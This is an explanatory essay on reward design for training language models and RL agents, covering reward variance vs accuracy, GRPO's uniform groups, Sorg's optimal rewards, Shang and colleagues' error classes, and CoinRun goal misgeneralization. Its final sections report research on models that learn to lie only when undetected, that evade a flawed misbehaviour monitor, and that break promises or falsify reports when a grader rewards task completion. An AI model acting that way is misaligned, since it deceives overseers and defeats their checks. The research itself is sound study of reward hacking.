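Razin and colleagues needed a true reward they could measure, so they used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, in place of human preferences. The starting policy was the language model Pythia-2.8B, finetuned on example answers. They trained five reward models on prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The pairs of answers came from the starting policy for 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or none of the prompts, and from UltraFeedback for the rest. ArmoRM chose the better answer in each pair. They made a sixth reward model by multiplying ArmoRM's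 scores by 0.001 on half of the training prompts, which makes the scores for each of those prompts nearly equal but keeps their order.

They then rescaled each reward model's scores to a total variance of 1 across 500 prompts with ten outputs each. On this scale, the reward variance is the share of the variation between outputs to the same prompt. The rest is variation between prompts, which the policy can't learn from.

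| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on UltraFeedback's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% policy outputs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Flattened ArmoRM | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM (true reward) | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

They trained the policy on each reward three times, for six epochs (three passes through the prompts). The true reward rose much more slowly under the flattened ArmoRM than under less accurate reward models. In the first couple of epochs, one of the trained reward models raised the true reward more than ArmoRM itself did. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the trained reward models, and in some runs it fell because of reward hacking. The policy also drifted less from its starting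 point in reaching a given true reward when the reward model was accurate.

After one epoch, reward variance correlated at 0.98 with the rise in the training reward and at 0.83 with the rise in the true reward. Accuracy correlated negatively with the rise in the true reward, at −0.28 when measured on the policy's outputs and −0.51 when measured on UltraFeedback's outputs. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the true reward best, with a correlation of 0.94.

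These figures come from only six reward models, and the flattened one affects them heavily because it was designed to have perfect accuracy and very low variance. The other five have the same ranking by variance as by accuracy on the policy's outputs, so those five alone can't show which of the two matters.

In four sets of runs with the smaller Pythia-1B, variance still predicted the rise in the training reward, with correlations from 0.66 to 0.94, but its correlations with the rise in the true reward were only 0.26 to 0.41. The average of variance and accuracy correlated better with the rise in the true reward in all four sets, though only slightly in one. One set used a different reward model as the true reward, which makes it less likely that the results depend on a quirk of ArmoRM. None of these experiments measured what people would have preferred.

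Razin and colleagues leave open how to give a reward model more variance. In preliminary tests, multiplying all the rewards by a constant didn't change the trends, and they point out that it also multiplies the noise in the estimated gradients. They suggest training reward models to put larger margins between good and bad outputs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) tries something similar with a learned cost function, adding a training term that favours higher variance. It argues that this raises an upper bound on the size of the policy gradient, which allows larger updates but doesn't guarantee them.

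### Different teachers for different language models

To test Theorem 3, Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four public reward models. The table gives each reward model's score on RewardBench, a widely used accuracy benchmark, and the rise in the true reward for three starting policies:

| Reward model | RewardBench score | Pythia-1B, finetuned | Llama-3.2-1B, finetuned | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
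|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 90.9 | 0.148 | 0.278 | 0.124 |
| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 88.4 | 0.176 | 0.280 | 0.105 |
| RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 74.5 | 0.173 | 0.320 | 0.097 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 65.4 | 0.108 | 0.274 | 0.101 |

RM-Tulu-V2-8B was the best teacher for the finetuned Llama model and the worst for the Instruct version. It beat GRM-Llama-3.2-3B on the finetuned model and trailed it on the Instruct version, both times by more than the variation between runs.

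RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance of the four reward models for all three policies, and the scores it gave rose the most in training, by 0.90 for the finetuned Llama model. But it was also the least accurate, ranking only 64% to 68% of pairs of the policies' outputs correctly, and it was never the best of the four for training a policy.

Variance and accuracy don't explain every result. For Pythia-1B, the two GRM models were equally accurate on the policy's outputs, at 70%. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B had the higher variance (0.53 against 0.41), yet GRM-Gemma-2-2B taught better. The reversals were less visible with larger policies. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B has the highest RewardBench score of the four reward models, and it came first with each of three policies of about 3 billion parameters, although its lead was negligible in one case. Theorem 3 proves that rankings can reverse but doesn't show how often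 they will.

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found a similar dependence on the language model. In their harder accuracy benchmark, a reward model usually has to pick the one good answer out of four. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with performance in best-of-N sampling, where only the ranking of answers matters. The score predicted the results of PPO training much less well. When they trained one language model with each of 17 reward models, those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 gave similarly good results. Some of the highest scorers gave much worse results because they came from a different base model than the policy or had learned from different prompts. Such a mismatch could lower either the reward's variance or its accuracy on the policy's own outputs, and the comparison doesn't show which.

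Accuracy predicts training results better when the test suits the task. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) also trained a language model with 17 reward models. Accuracy on an existing multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in the results, while accuracy on a new benchmark of cultural awareness explained more than 60%. *R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that write out their reasons. The accuracy of their verdicts predicted training results only weakly, but a measure that also checked the reasons correlated at 0.95 with the results on one dataset. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) adjusted accuracy for how much each ranking error harms training. This usually improved the predictions, but some remained weak.

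### Groups of answers with identical scores

The same failure can occur when nobody has to learn the reward from comparisons. For maths problems, a program can check the final answer and give a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the checker is reliable, this reward never ranks a wrong answer above a right one. Many developers train on such rewards with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the model produces a group of answers, often eight or sixteen, and each answer has the advantage

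(its reward − the group's average) / the group's standard deviation.

Dividing by the standard deviation removes differences in scale between prompts. A group with scores of 0 and 0.02 gets essentially the same update as one with scores of 0 and 1 in the same places. But if all the answers have the same score, every advantage is zero. *ExTra* (2026) notes that only the drift penalty, if there is one, then has any effect.

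If a model solves a problem with probability p, eight attempts will all succeed or all fail with probability p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸. That is less than 1% when p is 0.5, 43% when p is 0.1 or 0.9, and 92% when p is 0.01. A uniform group wastes computation, though it doesn't push the policy in the wrong direction. When a hard problem does produce a mixed group, dividing by the group's standard deviation gives the rare success a lot of weight, as *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) points out. A single right answer among eight has an advantage of √7, or about 2.6, compared with 1 for each right answer when half are right. The weight is just as large if the model reached the right answer by luck.

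Uniform groups are common. In *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, He, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained six models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on maths problems of intermediate difficulty, in groups of eight. The share of uniform groups ranged from 45% for the smallest model to 28% for the largest. For one model with 1.5 billion parameters, 24.8% of groups were all wrong and 15.2% were all right. An all-right group usually means the model has little left to learn from the problem. An all-wrong group is more like the chess beginner's run of lost games, because the model still has much to learn but gets no differences in reward to learn from.

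*DAPO* (2025) found that the number of all-right prompts kept growing during training, which left fewer and fewer useful prompts in each batch. In *Train Less, Learn More* (2026), the share of all-wrong problems correlated at −0.86 with relative performance across training checkpoints. He and colleagues compared 245 training set-ups and found a correlation of −0.79 between the share of uniform groups in the first 100 steps and final accuracy. These correlations don't show how much the uniform groups themselves lower performance. The 245 set-ups differed in model size, problem difficulty and group size, and a weak model on hard problems would produce more all-wrong groups and end up less accurate anyway.

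### Replacing uniform groups or learning from them

Trainers can discard uniform groups and sample more prompts until the batch is full. *DAPO* does this and reports reaching the same performance faster, but the method requires generating extra answers. *ReToolSQL* (2026), a system for training models to write database queries, draws 12 candidate prompts for each one it needs and generates 16 answers to each candidate, or 192 answers per place in the batch. It does, however, discard uniform groups before the more compute-intensive part of the update. *LEEPS* (2026) tries to avoid generating the extra answers by predicting which prompts will give mixed results before the model answers them.

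Choosing prompts by variance alone isn't ideal either. A problem that the model solves 10% of the time has the same reward variance as one that it solves 90% of the time, but the model has much more to gain from the first. *ReNCE* (2026) got better results by keeping only prompts that the model got right at least once but no more than half the time in its sampled answers than by discarding only those it always got right or always got wrong.

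Another approach is to change the advantage so that uniform groups produce an update. He et al. include made-up rewards when computing the group's average and standard deviation. If eight answers are all wrong, one made-up reward of 0.1 gives each real answer an advantage of about −0.35, so the update makes all eight less likely. When every answer in a group is right, the made-up rewards are below 1, so the update makes the answers more likely.

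They compared this method with the alternatives on a 7-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, was 65.0% with plain GRPO, 67.1% when they dropped the uniform groups, and 68.3% with DAPO's resampling, which needed 1.8 times as many generated answers. Their own method reached 74.1% without extra answers. Their results on GSM8K, a set of easier school problems, make this gain harder to interpret. The same model scored 86.3% there before this training, 65.3% after plain GRPO, and 69.7% after their method. Five of their six models did worse on GSM8K after training with either method than before.

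*Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) uses a simpler rule that gives every right answer an advantage of +1 and every wrong one −1, regardless of the other answers in the group. It proves that the average update from all-wrong groups raises the chance that at least one answer in a group will be right. But that update is proportional to how quickly the chance of a right answer changes as the policy changes, which under the softmax rule is close to zero when the model almost never finds the right answer. The policy can learn only what to avoid from an all-wrong group, and the probability it takes away from those answers may go to other wrong ones.

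*ReDit* (2025) adds random noise to right-or-wrong rewards and reports faster training and better results. It justifies this with Razin and colleagues' theorems, because noise raises reward variance. But noise with the same average for every answer doesn't separate good answers from bad ones, so the theorems don't explain the gain. When every answer in a group has the same original reward, GRPO would divide the noise by its own standard deviation, producing full-sized updates in random directions.

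Groups in which every answer is right are easier to use, because a model can learn by imitating a successful answer without comparing it with a failure. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) describes methods that train models this way. They keep these groups but still have to discard groups in which every answer is wrong, because those contain no successful answer to imitate.

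## Wrong rewards that teach better than the right one

The remedies for uniform groups change how an algorithm uses its reward. A designer can also train the agent on a different reward altogether. Sorg calls the search for the best one the optimal reward problem:

best agent's reward = the candidate reward R for which an agent trained on R earns the highest average return under the designer's reward

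If the candidates include the designer's reward, the best candidate must do at least as well as that reward. How much better another reward can do depends on the agent.

### Fish or bait

Sorg tested this in a six-by-six grid with walls and an endless supply of worms in one corner and fish in another. The agent could eat worms where it found them, but to eat a fish, it had to pick up a worm and carry it to the fish without eating it. The designer's reward was 1 for eating a fish and 0.04 for eating a worm. The agent used Q-learning and chose a random action 10% of the time. Its lifetime ranged from 1,000 to 50,000 steps.

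For each lifetime, Sorg searched for the best three rewards between −1 and 1 for eating a fish, eating a worm and eating nothing. Sorg compared these with the designer's reward plus whichever constant worked best. Adding a constant keeps the designer's preferences but changes how a Q-learner explores, so choosing the best one made the comparison fair to the designer's reward.

Agents given the best reward did better than agents given the designer's reward at every lifetime, though only slightly for lifetimes up to 25,000 steps. They earned most of their return from fish once they had 26,000 steps to live, while agents given the designer's reward needed about 40,000. For lifetimes beyond 40,000 steps, their lead was steady and worth about 450 fish.

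The winning numbers depended on the lifetime:

- Below about 12,000 steps, the agent doesn't have time to learn to fish. The best reward was slightly positive for worms and zero for fish.
- Between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the agent could learn to fish but wouldn't have enough time left to benefit. The best reward was strongly positive for worms and strongly negative for fish.
- From 26,000 steps, the best reward was strongly positive for fish and strongly negative for worms, which discouraged the agent from eating its bait.

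In the middle range, the best reward reverses the designer's ranking of fish and worms. An agent trained with it does better at the intended goal, even though the reward states the wrong one. The best reward also depends on the agent's settings. An agent that acts randomly more often has more trouble carrying a worm without eating it, so it needs a longer lifetime before fishing is worthwhile.

### Why only limited agents gain

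Sorg tested how the gain depends on an agent's limits, using an agent that looks for a worm at the end of one of three corridors. Each time it eats the worm, another appears in a different corridor. The agent plans a fixed number of steps ahead, and eight steps are enough to reach the worm from anywhere. If it plans fewer than eight, it often finds no reward in any of its plans and moves at random.

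Sorg added a bonus for actions the agent hadn't recently taken in its current situation. The bonus made agents with short planning horizons search more systematically and eat more worms. It made no difference to an agent that planned zero steps ahead, because such an agent acts randomly under any reward. It also didn't help an agent that planned eight or more steps ahead, because the designer's reward already led to optimal behaviour.

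The most useful wrong reward depends on what the agent does badly. In another of Sorg's experiments, the agent couldn't model a dark room accurately. With the best reward, the agent went the long way around the room, although one with a good model would have walked straight through.

Potential-based shaping can't always give limited agents the reward they need. It leaves the best policy unchanged, but a limited agent may do better by aiming for a different one. Sorg proved that, for a planning agent, shaping has the same effect as adding an estimate of future value at the point where each plan stops. If the agent evaluates everything before that point exactly, a perfect estimate corrects for its short horizon and no other reward can do better. But planners for large problems sample only some of the possible futures, so they also make errors before that point. A reward that depends on the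 route can compensate for some of these errors in ways that shaping can't, because a potential's bonuses cancel out along the route.

In small mazes with pits, agents with unrestricted rewards came close to optimal behaviour at every horizon Sorg tested and did better than agents with potentials. In the board game Othello, unrestricted rewards had no advantage when the program looked two moves ahead, but they beat every potential Sorg tried when it looked 16 moves ahead. At 32 moves, the best reward and the best potential were statistically indistinguishable.

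These comparisons leave out the computation needed to find the better reward, as Sorg acknowledges. The fish-or-bait search covered 39 values for each of the three numbers, or 59,319 combinations for each lifetime, and evaluating each combination required running the agent repeatedly. Sorg also developed a method that needs less computation, which adjusts the reward by gradient steps while the agent is running. Both methods require the designer to measure how well the agent is doing at the real goal.

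### One bird, two rewards

Byrnes's essay *Reward Is Not Enough*, a reply to Silver and colleagues, describes a learner that needs two different rewards at once. A young bird has a built-in circuit that rates how good its song sounds. To learn the song, the bird needs more reward for singing better. But it also has to decide whether to practise or look for food, and for that decision practice should be more rewarding when the song is bad, because that is when the bird needs more practice.

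Suppose the quality of a bird's song runs from 0 to 1 and looking for food earns a reward of 0.5. If practice earns a reward equal to the song's quality, a beginner at 0.2 will stop practising and look for food. If practice earns 1 minus the quality, the beginner gets 0.8 and keeps practising. But improving to 0.3 lowers the reward to 0.7, so the bird learns to sing worse. Rewarding improvement doesn't solve the problem either, because a bird that improves slowly gets very little for the practice it needs.

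The solution is to send one signal to the part of the brain that controls the song and another to the part that decides how the bird spends its time. Byrnes reports that real birds evolved this arrangement.

This problem also comes from a limit of the learner. A bird that could foresee the benefits of singing well as an adult would practise now, even if its early songs brought little reward. Byrnes considers rewarding the bird for wanting to sing well, but doubts that most birds can have that thought. He suggests, without a specific plan, that an AI system might also need separate reward signals for its work and for communicating honestly. Otherwise, a reward for inventing a better solar panel could also teach the system to manipulate the people it reports to.

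### How a mediocre answer delays the best one

Shang and colleagues found that a wrong reward can also help policy-gradient training. Suppose a language model gives one of three answers to a prompt:

| Answer | Starting probability | True reward | Altered reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worthless | 0.899 | 0 | 0 |
| Mediocre | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Best | 0.001 | 1 | 1 |

The average true reward is 0.051. At the start of training on the true reward, the logits of the two better answers grow at these rates, times the learning rate:

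mediocre: 0.1 × (0.5 − 0.051) = 0.0449

best: 0.001 × (1 − 0.051) = 0.000949

The best answer has the higher reward, but the mediocre answer's logit grows about 47 times as fast because the model gives that answer 100 times as often.

When training uses exact averages, and time is measured as the learning rate times the number of updates, the mediocre answer reaches 90% probability after about 27 units. Almost every answer then earns close to the average reward, so the updates become tiny. The best answer's probability rises briefly as the worthless answer declines, then falls below one in 10,000. The model takes about 30,000 units to switch to the best answer.

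The altered reward gives the mediocre answer 0. The average is now 0.001, and the rates are

mediocre: 0.1 × (0 − 0.001) = −0.0001

best: 0.001 × (1 − 0.001) = 0.000999

Only the best answer's logit grows. The average true reward reaches 0.9 after about 600 units, roughly 50 times sooner than when training uses the true reward.

The altered reward is worse for shorter training runs, though. A model trained on it gives mostly worthless answers for more than 500 units, while a model trained on the true reward earns nearly 0.5 from early on. The altered reward also has lower variance at the start, so choosing the reward with the higher initial variance would favour the true reward, even though it teaches the best answer more slowly.

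Shang and colleagues proved that the delay under the true reward can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare enough. Their theorem assumes that the model already gives the mediocre answer nearly 90% of the time or more, so it doesn't cover this example. If the best answer starts with probability P, training takes at least a constant times (1/P)^(14/13) with the true reward, but at most a constant times 1/P with the altered one. In their simulations, training still stalled on the mediocre answer when it started at only 50%, and it stalled for longer when the best answer was rarer.

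The theorem also assumes that training on one answer doesn't directly change another's logit, but in a neural network it can. If the mediocre answer is a proof with one gap, for example, learning to write it may also make the complete proof more likely. Shang and colleagues show that when the two answers are similar enough, scoring the mediocre one low can stop the model from ever learning the best one. When learning one answer directly lowers the other's logit, the model stalls longer at the mediocre answer, and some models never get past it even with the true reward.

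### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Shang and colleagues classify errors in a reward by their effect on training:

| Error | Condition | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|
| A mediocre answer gets a low score | Its true reward is above the policy's starting average, and it starts out more likely than the best answer | Beneficial: the policy doesn't stall on it |
| An answer gets a wrong score below the policy's starting average score | It isn't the best answer | Benign: it wouldn't gain probability anyway |
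| A rare answer gets a wrong score | The starting policy almost never gives it | Benign: it hardly affects the updates |
| A bad answer gets a middling score | The score is between the policy's starting average and the best answer's score, and the bad answer starts out more likely than the best | Harmful: the policy can stall on it |
| A bad answer gets a higher score than the best answer | None | Harmful: training can lead to reward hacking |

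Errors on rare answers may become harmful as training goes on, because the guarantee weakens quickly. Suppose a rare answer's score is off by 1, and the designer wants the error to change the resulting policy's probability of any set of answers by at most 0.1. If the logits are independent, the theorem guarantees this for one unit of training when the answer's starting probability is below about one in 110,000. For two units, the probability must be below about one in 2.4 billion. These conditions are stricter than necessary, but in the example, an answer that started at a probability of one in a thousand took over within about 600 units. A worthless answer would have taken over just as quickly if it had mistakenly received the only score of 1.

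### Accuracy that ignores harmless mistakes

This classification suggests a better way to measure a reward model's accuracy. Shang and colleagues propose harm-aware accuracy, which counts a pair as correct if

score of the worse answer < the larger of (score of the better answer, policy's average score for the prompt).

Harm-aware accuracy does not count a wrong ranking as an error when the worse answer scores below average, since training is unlikely to make that answer more common. The designer needs to sample a few answers from the policy to estimate the average, so the same reward model can have a different harm-aware accuracy for each policy.

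To test the measure, they trained four language models, each with 13 different reward models, with ArmoRM again standing in for the true reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the rise in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, and choosing a reward model by harm-aware accuracy usually lost less true reward. The trends were similar when a GPT model judged the trained models' answers. But the correlations stayed below 0.4 and were sometimes negative. Adding extra weight for answers the policy was likely to produce didn't consistently help.

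These measures can fail to predict whether a reward model will help or harm a policy. The reward model internlm2-1_8b-reward ranked 82.8% of pairs correctly. When Shang and colleagues trained OLMo-2-1B-SFT with it, the true reward rose by 0.281, the largest gain from any of the 13 reward models. When they trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with it, the true reward fell by 1.945, although the other 12 all produced gains. Its harm-aware accuracy was almost the same for the two policies, at 85.4% and 85.0%. Four reward models with lower harm-aware accuracy for the Llama model raised its true reward by 0.35 to 0.42.

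Accuracy also predicted the results much less well when the researchers measured it on RewardBench 2 instead of the training prompts. They point out that rankings contain only coarse information about the true reward. A ranking doesn't show whether the better of two answers is excellent or merely less bad, which determines whether scoring it low is beneficial or harmful.

### Partial credit

Designers face a similar choice when a program can check parts of an answer. Shang and colleagues added two requirements, such as starting the response with a verb, to ordinary prompts. They trained language models with either a partial-credit reward, which gave 0.5 for each requirement the answer met, or an all-or-nothing reward, which gave 1 for meeting both and 0 otherwise.

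The designer wanted both requirements met, so the all-or-nothing reward was the true one. The three-answer example applies here, but with its two rewards in opposite roles. An answer that meets only one requirement is worth nothing to the designer, but partial credit gives it 0.5, and the model can get stuck producing answers like it.

When Qwen3-1.7B was much more likely at the start to meet one of two requirements than the other, partial credit could teach it only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach it both. When the two requirements were about equally likely to be met, both rewards usually worked. Results were similar with a Llama model and an OLMo model.

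The all-or-nothing reward was less dependable than this suggests. In the Qwen experiment with unequal requirements, the model learned both requirements in only about half the runs and neither in the rest. Success depended on the model meeting both by chance often enough to learn from it. Each training step used 16 prompts with 96 answers each. If the model meets both requirements once in 10,000 answers, a step has only about a 14% chance of including at least one success.

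Partial credit also worked for some pairs that were very unequal at the start. With it, the model quickly learned both requirements, while the all-or-nothing reward sometimes taught neither. The starting probabilities alone therefore don't determine which reward is better. Shang and colleagues cite work by Yiyou Sun and others suggesting that when a model almost never gives a fully correct answer, starting with partial credit and then switching to all-or-nothing can work better than using all-or-nothing throughout.

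### The case for an accurate reward

Reward hacking means gaining proxy reward in ways that don't serve the intended goal or that harm it. It can be hard to notice early in training because the true reward can rise at first. Suppose a model gives a vague answer 80% of the time, a correct answer 10% of the time and a confident wrong answer 10% of the time. The true rewards are 0.3, 1 and 0, and the proxy rewards are 0.3, 0.9 and 1. At the start of training on the proxy, the average true reward rises, mainly because the vague answer becomes less common and the correct one more common. It rises about two thirds as fast as it would if the model were trained on the true reward. But the confident wrong answer has the highest proxy reward, so with enough training the model gives it almost every time and the average true reward falls to nearly 0.

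Training on an accurate reward may be slow, but more training doesn't eventually favour a worse answer, because the best answer always has the highest score. High accuracy alone doesn't guarantee this. If a reward model ranks a thousand answers correctly except for putting the worst one first, it still orders 99.8% of pairs correctly, but long enough training on it can lead to the worst answer.

An accurate reward is also safer if the training method changes. In the example with the mediocre answer, best-of-N sampling with N = 4 averages about 0.18 when it selects answers by the true reward, but only about 0.05 when it selects them by the altered reward that helped policy-gradient training. The altered reward gives mediocre and worthless answers the same score, and the best answer seldom appears among the four.

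Sorg's best rewards depend on the training budget in a similar way. With the reward that worked best for a lifetime of 25,000 steps, the agent learned to live on worms. By step 26,000, an agent that had learned to fish from a different reward had overtaken it. A designer who chooses a wrong reward because it teaches well therefore needs to know the training method and how long training will last.

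Before training, the designer can check only some of the conditions in Shang and colleagues' classification. Sampling the policy's answers shows which are common and which score above average. People can then judge the high-scoring answers, where harmful errors are most likely to matter. But an answer is mediocre only relative to the best one, which the designer may never have seen. The designer also can't easily tell whether learning one answer will help or hinder learning another. Answers too rare to appear in the first samples may become common later, so people need to keep checking new samples during training.

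The most direct way to test a candidate reward is to train an agent on it and evaluate the agent on the designer's reward, as Sorg did. A short trial run can reveal a reward that fails immediately, but it can miss reward hacking that starts later, or lead the designer to reject a reward that teaches slowly at first but eventually produces the best behavior. In RLHF, the evaluation has to rely on further human judgments, which may contain the same errors as the comparisons used to build the reward model.

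## A correct reward that teaches a different aim

CoinRun is a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left end of a level and has to reach a coin while dodging enemies and obstacles. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on the game to test what agents learn from a correct reward. Reaching the coin gave a reward of 10 and everything else gave 0, so the reward stated the goal exactly. But in every training level the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

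The agent was a neural network that saw only the pixels on the screen. It trained with PPO, the method from the lava experiments, for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels. It became good at reaching the end of a level. Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in a random reachable place in each level. The agent still dodged enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end.

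Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. In situations that differ from training, the agent keeps its abilities but pursues a goal other than the one its reward states. An agent that started bumping into enemies when the coin moved would have lost its abilities instead. To tell these failures apart, they calculate the probability that a run came from an agent heading for some goal rather than from a fixed rule that reacts to whatever is in front of it. On a 20-by-20 grid, a policy that walked to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, while one that wandered at random after starting somewhere new had a probability of 0.07.

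### What decides between tied policies

On the training levels, "go to the coin" and "go right" lead to the same place and earn the same return, so neither the reward nor more training on those levels can distinguish them. If the designer had mistakenly rewarded reaching the right-hand end, the learner would have received the same rewards. The robot on the grid had a similar tie between policies that differed only in squares it never visited. In CoinRun the tie matters because the agent is later placed in situations it didn't encounter in training.

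When two strategies earn the same reward, the learner's starting point can determine which one it learns. Suppose an agent picks a strategy at the start of each level. At first it goes right 10% of the time, heads for the coin 1% of the time, and otherwise earns nothing. The logit for going right initially grows ten times as fast as the logit for heading for the coin, because each update is proportional to the strategy's probability. By the time the agent succeeds in 99% of levels, it goes right in 98.6% of them and heads for the coin in 0.4%, so the ratio has grown from ten to one to about 250 to one. The essay *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* calls this kind of effect "rich-get-richer". A penalty for drifting from the starting policy limits the effect, but even the best policy under that penalty keeps the initial ratio of ten to one.

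A real network's biases also affect which strategy it learns. Langosco and colleagues expect networks to learn substitutes for the intended goal that depend on simpler features or give more frequent feedback. Some of their other experiments show such biases. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it had learned the colour rather than the shape. In another game, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Training had twice as many chests as keys. When they reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although it needed only half of them.

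Different parts of one learner can learn different substitutes for the intended goal. The CoinRun agent's critic gave high values to positions at the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to those values. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, although an agent aiming for what the critic valued most would have stopped at the wall.

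In CoinRun, the reward expresses the task correctly but fails to teach it. Even on the test levels, it ranks policies that collect the coin above policies that miss it. Unlike the agents that never found the opening in the lava, the CoinRun agent didn't fail for lack of feedback. Shaping wouldn't help, because on the training levels the distance to the coin is also the distance to the right-hand end. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) reproduced the CoinRun result and concluded that a correct specification doesn't guarantee a correct goal.

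### Lying and getting caught

Steven Byrnes, who described the songbird's two rewards, contrasts "negative reward for lying" with "negative reward for getting caught lying". A trainer can deduct reward only for lies that a person or a program detects, so the agent receives the same rewards whichever rule the trainer has in mind. If some lies go undetected during training, the reward fails to express the goal of not lying. If every lie is detected, the reward is correct, but the agent may still learn to avoid getting caught rather than to avoid lying.

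If the detector catches every lie in training, the reward ranks honesty above lying in every training situation, but it can still fail to teach honesty. A policy of never lying and a policy of lying only when nobody can tell behave identically in training and receive the same reward. Which one the agent learns depends on its starting point and biases, as in CoinRun. The two policies first differ when the agent meets a situation where a lie would go unnoticed.

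If the detector misses some lies, the reward itself ranks the policies wrongly. Suppose an agent has failed at a task and can either admit it, which earns 0, or lie, which earns 1. Detection deducts 5. The detector catches every lie about whether a program runs and no lie about whether the agent checked its sources, and the two kinds of task are equally common. The average rewards are

- 0 for always admitting failure,
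- −1.5 for always lying,
- 0.5 for lying only about sources.

The agent that lies selectively gets the highest reward. Raising the deduction to 500 wouldn't change this, because the deduction never applies to that agent. Here the reward doesn't specify honesty, so an agent that learns to lie about sources has learned the goal the reward specifies.

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Cloud, 2026) shows this happening in experiments with language models. The training reward was flawed, and the monitor for misbehaviour made systematic errors. When models were penalised for outputs that the monitor flagged, they learned to exploit the reward in ways that the monitor didn't detect. Discarding the flagged outputs didn't prevent the misbehaviour either.

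Cloud's remedy leaves the monitor's flags out of the reward. Training on flagged outputs changes only a separate set of added parameters, which the developers delete afterwards. Because being flagged does not lower the reward, the model has no incentive to hide what it does. In models with 135 million to 8 billion parameters, the method reduced or stopped the unintended behaviour while preserving the gains on the intended tasks.

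### Testing whether a model follows its grader

Byrnes's pair is one case of a more general tie. In much of the training of language models, an automated grader scores the outputs. A model that does what its developers intend and a model that does whatever the grader rewards behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI found a way to separate them by changing what the model believes about the grader. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Their test has four steps:

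1. Describe a fictional world in which the grader prefers one thing and another authority, such as the users, prefers the opposite. For example, the grader likes list comprehensions and the users like for-loops, which are two ways of writing the same Python code.
2. Have a language model expand each authority's preference into about 4,600 documents, such as memos, news articles and blog posts.
3. Finetune one copy of the tested model on these documents, and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
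4. Give both copies the same coding tasks and calculate

gap = (share of comprehensions when the grader prefers them and users don't) − (share when users prefer them and the grader doesn't).

A positive gap means that the model favours the grader's preferences. The documents must put the two authorities in conflict because, if they described only the grader's taste, a model that aims to please users might infer that users share it. The documents also never describe how AI models behave, so the model can't simply copy behaviour it has read about there. Højmark and colleagues use finetuning instead of stating the preferences in the prompt because a model could recognise such a prompt as a test.

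They checked the method on three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, each trained to please a different authority: the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. The gaps mostly pointed to the authority that the version had been trained to please. The exception was the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks.

Højmark and colleagues then tested four checkpoints, or saved stages, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour grew during training, while the gaps between other pairs of authorities changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on two of the four main task sets and uncertain on the other two.

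Their most striking result concerns honesty. The model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then can finish its coding task only by breaking the promise. One copy of each checkpoint had learned from the documents that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy had learned the reverse. They broke the promise this often:

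| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed a similar pattern. When the documents said the grader rewards honesty, the late checkpoint kept its promise more often than the early one. A developer who tested the checkpoints only under that condition would have concluded that training had made the model more honest.

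Training that rewards cheating seems to strengthen the tendency. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models on coding tasks that they could pass by editing the tests. For gpt-oss-120b, the average gap in the grader's favour on one feature of coding style rose from 33 points in the original model to 86 in the cheating version. For Kimi K2.5, it rose less, from 2 points to 15.

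The evidence that reward-seeking grows during ordinary training comes from a single run, and mostly from short coding tasks. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the test on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a null result on a new model is hard to interpret, because the documents may not have changed the model's beliefs enough. The null result could also be real, if Olmo's training left it less inclined to pursue what the grader rewards. The o3 result shows that a training run can produce reward-seeking, but nobody yet knows how often this happens.

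### Is reward what a trained agent aims for?

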